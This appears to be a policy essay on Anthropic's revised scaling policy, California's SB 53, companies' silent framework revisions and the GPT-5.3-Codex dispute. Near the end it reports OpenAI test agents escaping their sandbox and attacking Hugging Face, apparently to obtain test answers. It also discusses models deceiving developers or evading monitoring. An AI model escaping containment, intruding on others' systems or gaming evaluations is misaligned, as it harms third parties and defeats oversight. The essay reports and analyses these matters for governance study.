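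The company must also be open about arguments that rely on its competitors. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, but goes ahead partly because its rivals' models pose the same risk anyway, the Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

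Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that meets the new threshold for automating research and the public version leaves out so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewer then sees a nearly complete version and publishes an assessment, which may criticise Anthropic. Anthropic defends the high bar for requiring a review by pointing out that no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews.

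The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments" and grades its own progress. In February 2026, for instance, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such flaws. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached the goal on 6 October, using an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September.

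This goal was specific enough that the company could publicly miss it, which makes it more useful than a vague promise about a distant safety level. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had been met, and missing it wouldn't have delayed any model.

#### The appendix on competitors

The remaining part of the pause commitment is in an appendix and covers three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet the threshold for automating research.

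- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **All competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
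- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments do not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. One duty to delay requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, and the other requires all its competitors to be careful, so neither applies. A single careless competitor can therefore release Anthropic from the second duty, even if every other company is careful.

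The evidence would also be hard to get. Anthropic admits it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky himself expects little good or harm from the appendix as written, and sees it mainly as a signal of what the company intends.

### Why Anthropic made the change

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy.

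The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed one, the evidence would be strong enough to persuade other companies and governments. But when its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

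The political climate had turned against regulation. Governments had moved slowly, and, according to Anthropic, they now cared more about competitiveness and economic growth. Discussions of safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level".

**No company could build the strongest safeguards alone.** Anthropic cited RAND's Security Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from national security agencies.

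The third reason is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic moved Security Level 4 into its recommendations, and what RAND wrote about Level 5 does not show that Level 4 is impossible. Karnofsky makes the argument more candidly. The company's leaders thought that models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have security that could withstand state attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. He thought this would be a bad idea for Anthropic. But the old policy prescribed a pause when safeguards were not ready. Anthropic had discovered that keeping its promise might require a long pause or slowdown, and decided that this was not worthwhile while other developers carried on.

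Karnofsky also argues that the pledge threatened honesty inside the company. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to one. Critics saw the pressure as evidence that Anthropic could not be trusted to govern itself, and thought it strange to respond by removing the consequences of crossing a threshold.

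#### How much the missing regulation explains

The original policy depended on regulation. In 2023, Karnofsky hoped that if politicians came to take the risks seriously, they would treat the companies' voluntary practices as a minimum and pass stricter laws. If they did not, voluntary practices might be the best anyone could get. His hope was reasonable at the time because prominent AI researchers had just begun to warn publicly of catastrophe, Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety, and President Biden was about to sign his executive order on AI.

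The hope was only partly fulfilled. Anthropic counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice among the policy's successes, because they require developers to publish frameworks like its own. But no law required particular safeguards, or a pause without them. Karnofsky concluded that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does yet. A promise to pause was therefore unlikely to become law, because no company had ever had to keep one.

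Yet Karnofsky also denies that disappointment over regulation prompted the rewrite. He says the disappointment was not new and he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which took place in the same weeks as the release, is also unlikely to have been the original cause. Commercial pressure is harder to rule out. Critics pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to gain financially from continued development, and the company's argument about falling behind is partly an argument about competition.

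Anthropic thought a pause would achieve little, probably because no law would have stopped its rivals from continuing. Writing the thresholds into law would not have made them easier to measure. The tests would have been just as ambiguous, and companies would have had the same reason to find that their models fell just below the thresholds.

### The collective-action problem in numbers

Anthropic mainly argues that one company's pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. A simple example shows why this problem is hard to solve with promises. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a company, counting both its profits and its concern for safety.

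Two companies have each trained a model whose safeguards are not ready. Each must choose to delay or proceed. In each cell, the first number is Company A's result and the second is Company B's.

| | B delays | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A proceeds** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B delays, A gets 6 by delaying and 8 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by delaying and 3 by proceeding. So A gets 2 more by proceeding, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both proceed and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had delayed.

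A penalty for proceeding changes the result if it is larger than the gain of 2 from proceeding. If a penalty of 3 is certain, a company that proceeds gets 5 instead of 8 when the other delays, and 0 instead of 3 when the other proceeds, so delaying is better in both cases. But companies also consider how likely the penalty is. If a penalty of 3 has a 50 percent chance of being enforced, the average penalty is only 1.5, so both would still proceed. The chance has to be higher than two-thirds for the average penalty to exceed 2.

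Doubts about enforcement and federal preemption lower this chance, so even a heavy penalty may not be enough. The penalty may also be too small. If the gain of 2 points were worth $200 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million would equal 0.01 points. And if a developer's framework doesn't include a commitment to pause, the state has no such commitment to enforce.

Anthropic's appendix on competitors proposes a way to solve the problem without a penalty. If A and B each promise to delay as long as the other does, they will either both delay (6 each) or both proceed (3 each), so both do better by delaying. But each company has to be able to check what the other is doing, because a company that delays while its rival secretly proceeds ends up with 1.

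Karnofsky doubts that the example fits the industry. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity to catch up, and would not want everyone to delay. Suppose B values a joint delay at only 2 points. B would then prefer that both companies proceed, which gives it 3 points, so an exchange of promises could not persuade it to delay. If A delays, B gets 8 points by proceeding and 2 by delaying, so only a penalty that is sure to be imposed and is greater than 6 points would stop it. If Karnofsky is right about such companies, the case for binding rules is stronger than Anthropic's official account suggests, because voluntary coordination would fail even if the companies trusted each other completely.

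### Objections to the change

#### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky stresses that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that the escape clause was public. Many people nevertheless understood the pledge as binding. One critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses before the Sirens. An employee whom critics quoted replied that he had only been explaining the policy as it stood at the time and had not promised that it would stay the same.

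That defence is accurate about the text but does not address the purpose of a commitment. A promise to pause is useful because it should hold when pausing becomes expensive, and a company that can rewrite it at that point has given outsiders little to rely on. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the wrong impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Williams and Freund add that the company failed to correct that impression, and they think people may reasonably have less confidence in the new commitments as a result.

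#### Whether companies can create the political will they say is missing

Anthropic describes the political climate as something it has to work within. Critics answered that a leading AI developer helps to create that climate. If its chief executive said publicly that the company could not keep its safety promises without a law, politicians might take more notice. Williams and Freund similarly argue that, by Anthropic's own logic, only strong regulation can solve the collective-action problem, so the company should press for it harder than it had by March 2026.

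A pause might itself have created political will. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, because Anthropic would have given up so much by pausing. In the example above, suppose B will proceed unless the government makes both companies delay. A gets 3 if it proceeds. If it pauses, it gets 6 if that persuades the government to act and 1 if it doesn't. Pausing is therefore better for A if it has more than a 40 percent chance of persuading the government.

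Karnofsky would put the chance much lower in the climate of early 2026. With the evidence still ambiguous, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire staff. He also argues that a leading company is more credible when it calls for everyone to slow down than one that has dropped out of the race. He doesn't rule out that a pause by Anthropic alone could be right in future, but doubts that anyone could define the right circumstances in advance.

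Anthropic later gave the subject more attention. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, in its Roadmap of 19 October 2026, the company planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

#### Whether competitors will copy the loosening

Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that others will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises, especially about pausing, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Karnofsky hopes that others will copy the whole approach. He also believes that such a policy would not have led any frontier company to pause significantly on its own.

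Some competitors already had their own exceptions. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic's split between company plans and industry recommendations closely resembles this approach. In that respect Anthropic moved towards its competitors, so they had less to copy than the critics feared.

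Such clauses also let a company use a rival's lower standard to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than the rival, but this limits the problem only if outsiders can compare the two companies' safeguards.

#### A mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, whose views are their own and not GovAI's, were rather negative about the revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, but this would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't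 follow.

They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a clear pledge to pause would face public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. A company that acknowledged high risk in a Risk Report and justified the release there would draw much less criticism. They were less worried about this than others were because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

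They also list promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. These promises are useful for testing the collective-action argument. Competition may explain why a company won't pause for months while its rivals continue, but it hardly explains why its board shouldn't have to approve a dangerous model.

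### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and Anthropic lists the changes on its website.

- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** clarified the threshold for automating AI research, and added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.
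- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** revised the research threshold again, and required public Risk Reports to show where Anthropic had removed material. It also reduced the number of employees who must be able to see the complete report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

The Trust's new powers partly address the complaint that Anthropic evaluates its own work. But reducing employees' access weakens a check on the company, because staff who can read the full report are well placed to notice if the public version is misleading.

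The thresholds also became more precise. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation. Anthropic would look for a doubled rate of progress. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). This is a very high bar, and both duties to delay in version 3.0's appendix on competitors apply only above the research threshold.

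Anthropic repeats in version 3.4 that it cannot commit alone to the industry-wide recommendations. Even so, on 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so a short delay may cost a company less than the payoffs above assume.

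## California's SB 53 and the documents companies publish under it

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, almost eight weeks after California's SB 53 made large developers' safety frameworks enforceable. But the law lets a company rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic had also made its pledge in a policy it called voluntary, and had written a separate document to comply with the law.

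### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have regulated how companies train models as well as what they publish. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. Independent assessors would have audited developers every year. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

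OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message he asked for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he convened a group of experts to advise the state. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out its recommendations.

SB 53 started out much narrower than SB 1047 and became even narrower before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists what was cut from the bill "to address opposition concerns" after the committee first approved it.

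| Subject | Earlier draft of SB 53 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
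| Revenue above which a developer counts as large | $100 million | $500 million |
| False or misleading statements | Prohibited | Prohibited, except for reasonable statements made in good faith |

Most of these changes make it harder for anyone outside the company's management to check what the company is doing. An auditor, a contractor or a member of the public reading an internal risk assessment could have noticed a problem that the published framework does not reveal.

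The San Francisco Public Press found that the wording of the whistleblower provisions changed between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final vote, but it is difficult to establish who requested which changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage if insiders revealed proprietary information. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Anthropic gave the office "technical assistance" and supported the bill, while trade groups such as TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it.

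The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. It approved the final version by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

SB 53 can protect whistleblowers before any harm has occurred. In the statute's text, as AGORA reproduces it, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the problem when it concluded that the final law mostly protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred. An older California law also continues to protect other employees who report violations.

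SB 53's whistleblower protections matter for safety frameworks because a company that breaks its own framework violates the law. A safety engineer who notices that the company skipped a test it had promised can tell the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. But SB 53 does not give this protection to a contractor who was supposed to run the test.

### What companies must publish

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased model weights. It must also cover risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

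The law does not set a standard for any of these subjects. The Assembly committee read the bill as requiring companies to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. So a company could presumably comply with the item on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses them.

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material modification, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material", and it doesn't require companies to list the changes or keep the old version available.

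When a large developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took under its framework. A model card, which some developers call a system card, can serve as the report. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

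Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The good-faith exception covers only statements. Suppose a company promises in its framework to get an outside test before every release, but releases a model without one because of a mistake in its records. If it reasonably believed the test had taken place, the law may excuse its statement that it had followed the framework, but the company has still broken its promise to test.

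Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, and only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and the law sets no civil penalty for failing to meet them.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage; and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be. Anthropic therefore regards only the framework as enforceable by the state.

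The Attorney General might disagree, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy quite well. The prohibition on misleading statements about risk management could apply to the policy too. But a company that wants to limit its liability still has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document.

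*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the most detailed evidence on how companies revise these documents. Its collection includes the changelog of Anthropic's compliance framework, which lists three revisions by July 2026. In the third, on 24 July, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research to match the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy it had published 16 days earlier. Anthropic wrote the compliance framework because of the law, but its voluntary policy still determined at least part of the content.

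Anthropic also promises in the compliance framework to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. The statute requires almost exactly this kind of justification, but not a changelog. However, by the time Zhu collected the document, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, so readers could see what the company said it had changed but couldn't check it.

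OpenAI took longer to publish a separate document. Its Frontier Governance Framework is dated 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. Zhu lists it as a companion to the older Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had already been in a public dispute over whether it had followed that older framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the company's first model to launch with a "High" cybersecurity rating, which OpenAI assigned as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Within days, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for such a model,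 in case it deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The disagreement is about whether a High cybersecurity rating alone was enough to require these safeguards for internal use. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous on this point. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

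OpenAI has a problem under either reading. Under the stricter one, it would have needed safeguards adequate for internal use, but OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that its monitoring worked after the fact and would not have met that standard. Under OpenAI's reading, the decision depended on long-range autonomy, which the company had no robust test for. It relied instead on substitute measures and the judgement of its internal experts. The Midas Project argued that these could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

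Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, but must not violate it or lie about it.

The law leaves open whose reading counts when a framework is unclear. If OpenAI's later explanation settles the matter, a company can protect itself by writing ambiguous commitments and clarifying them when they become inconvenient. The law also leaves open whether a clarification can amount to a material modification, which would require the company to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI put its clarification in the system card and said it would make the meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework.

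A court could answer both questions, but The Midas Project can't bring the case itself. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

### How companies revise their frameworks

Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would prevent companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments. Zhu's study is a good test of this claim because it compares what companies changed with what they told readers about the changes.

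Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, which gave twelve pairs of consecutive versions to compare in detail. The comparison produced 710 entries, each tracking a commitment from one version to the next or recording a new commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences.

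For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The account might announce the change and its direction, mention only the general subject, or leave the change out. Zhu calculates two rates of silence from the answers:

- Strict rate = (changes left out + changes mentioned only in general terms) ÷ all material changes
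- Lenient rate = changes left out ÷ all material changes

Anthropic, for example, made 86 material changes in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its account of the changes, it announced 28, mentioned 31 in general terms and left out 27. The strict rate, which counts both the general mentions and the omissions, is 67 percent (58 of 86), while the lenient rate, which counts only the omissions, is 31 percent (27 of 86). Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its promises, but did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

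| New version | Date | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| xAI, second draft | February 2025 | 1 | No account | No account | 100% |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| xAI | August 2025 | 34 | No account | No account | 63% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
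| xAI | December 2025 | 9 | No account | No account | 25% |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| xAI | June 2026 | 44 | No account | No account | 71% |
| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, the strict rate was 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. The gap matters because companies often used phrases such as "procedural commitments changed", which identify where a change was made without describing it.

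Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. This share excludes 173 new commitments. Counting all of those as improvements would lower it to about 48 percent. That is probably too generous, since a new promise to hold a meeting does not make up for a lost promise to pause, but companies were adding to their frameworks as well as loosening them.

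Companies were also less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. The strict rates were 70 percent for weakened promises and 52 percent for strengthened ones, but the lenient rates were close, at 33 and 30 percent. So companies were about equally likely to omit either kind of change, but more likely to describe the weakened promises vaguely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, because the people who write changelogs may care more about new measures.

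Longer accounts weren't clearly better. Accounts with more separate items tended to miss less, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most reliable format was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic publishes redlines for many of its revisions but did not publish one for version 3.0. Zhu found that the redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries had not fully explained.

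#### Before and after SB 53

After January 2026, the strict rate rose from 60 percent to 67 percent, and the lenient rate rose from 23 percent to 35 percent. Both rates should have fallen if the duty to justify changes made companies more open.

This comparison is a limited test of the law because it includes only three revisions with an account from before that date and five from after. One of the later five is from Naver, a South Korean company that California's law may not cover, and another is Anthropic's voluntary policy. Without those two, the later strict rate is 66 percent, so they do not explain the lack of improvement.

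A better explanation may be that the law lets a company justify a revision by explaining its general purpose, without listing the promises it changed. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. This improvement seems to require little extra work, since a company already has to know what it changed to decide whether the change is material.

xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 raises a more basic question of compliance. It contained 44 material changes, and Zhu found no account of them at all, although SB 53 by then required a published justification for material modifications. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have published a justification that Zhu missed. Still, a regulator could check this more easily than whether a safeguard works.

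#### How reliable the numbers are

A system based on Anthropic's Claude models first coded the changes, and Zhu reviewed some of the codes individually and spot-checked the rest. Other runs and other Claude models then repeated all or part of the work. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's models also helped to judge Anthropic's policy and those of its competitors, which is a little awkward, though Zhu has published the data so that others can check it.

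The models' labels agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a company had announced them. Two models that checked a sample of 50 entries for announcements scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. We can therefore be fairly confident that companies fail to explain many of their changes clearly, but much less confident about how many they don't mention at all.

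### Whether liability favours vaguer promises

In theory, SB 53 gives companies the same reason to be vague as consumer protection law does. It does require large developers to publish a framework, so they cannot avoid the legal risk by publishing nothing, but they can still choose how specific to be.

Several revisions fit this prediction. Microsoft's is the clearest case because the company itself named regulation as the reason. It used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require a review at least once a year, so the legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary standard.

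Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy called for security audits that included independent checks of its threat models and testing by "industry-renowned" experts. Zhu found the closest remaining commitment in the July 2026 compliance framework, which says only that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Although the state can enforce the newer commitment more easily, Anthropic can also meet it with much less effort.

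xAI removed a number. Until June 2026 it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new version replaces this with general criteria for acceptable "systemic risk". That is the EU's term, so European rules may explain the change better than California's.

However, weakening was already common before SB 53 took effect, when it made up 78 percent of changes to existing commitments, and its share fell slightly to 72 percent afterwards. Google DeepMind removed a numerical value from one of its research thresholds in September 2025, before Newsom signed the law. In its April 2026 revision, it strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Meta added 57 new commitments the same month, but also replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

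The version that xAI published on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, also looks like an improvement, because it weakened one commitment, strengthened three and added five. The law may deserve some credit, since a company preparing to comply might well make such changes. But six months later xAI weakened 24 commitments and strengthened 10.

Liability has probably made some individual promises vaguer, such as Microsoft's review schedule, but there is little sign that it has made frameworks vaguer overall. Competition and the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities had already given companies reasons to loosen their promises, and they did so before anyone could fine them for breaking one.

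### How much a $1 million fine deters

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is:

$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.00005, or 0.005 percent

The company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes, and the earlier draft's $10 million maximum in a little under four and a half hours. A developer with $500 million in revenue, just enough to count as large, would need about 17 and a half hours to earn $1 million.

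Delaying a release could easily cost more than the fine. Suppose a new model would bring in a tenth of the company's $20 billion yearly revenue. Each day of delay would then cost about $5.5 million in sales, so skipping a promised test that would delay the release by one day would save more than five times the maximum fine for a single violation. The Attorney General could seek more by alleging several violations, but the statute doesn't specify how to count them. Even 100 violations would cost the company at most $100 million, or 0.5 percent of its revenue.

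However, the fine may matter less to a company than the lawsuit needed to collect it. The Attorney General has to sue, and the case could produce evidence that the company broke its own safety promises. Customers and investors might care about this evidence, and people suing the company over some other harm could use it. A company that sells its models to banks or governments could lose far more than $1 million from such a finding.

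California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, also has a second way to put pressure on OpenAI, which does not depend on the wording of a safety framework. OpenAI agreed to conditions when the Attorney General allowed it to restructure in 2025. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, the most important condition requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

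Attorneys general outside California can also challenge developers without relying on SB 53. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and those of other states wrote to OpenAI about the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems and criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The intrusion had not triggered California's disclosure rules.

But the argument from reputation only works if people find out what a company did. The Midas Project could make its allegation within days because OpenAI's framework and system card were public, so SB 53's approach helped in that case. However, summaries of internal risk assessments are confidential, and many changes to frameworks are hard to spot. The audits and public assessments in the earlier draft would have made reputation a stronger deterrent, even with the same fine.

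OpenAI could easily afford the law's maximum fine, and its behaviour suggests that it does not find the law very threatening. It opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. But in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI may have wanted its competitors to face the same duties, or to repair its reputation after the summer's intrusion.

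## The Hugging Face intrusion and the duty to report incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents had been in force for half a year, but California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold".

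### The intrusion and its disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to a complaint California later filed, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the test answers. They accessed five customer datasets but, according to Hugging Face, affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

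OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected it, stopped it without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced this on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The victim therefore knew about the attack several days before the company whose agents carried it out. SB 53's reporting deadline is counted from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly has a later deadline.

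Once OpenAI had made the connection, it went public within about a day, faster than any of the laws would have required. The problem was that the event did not qualify as a reportable incident under those laws, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out:

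- **Compromised weights.** Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

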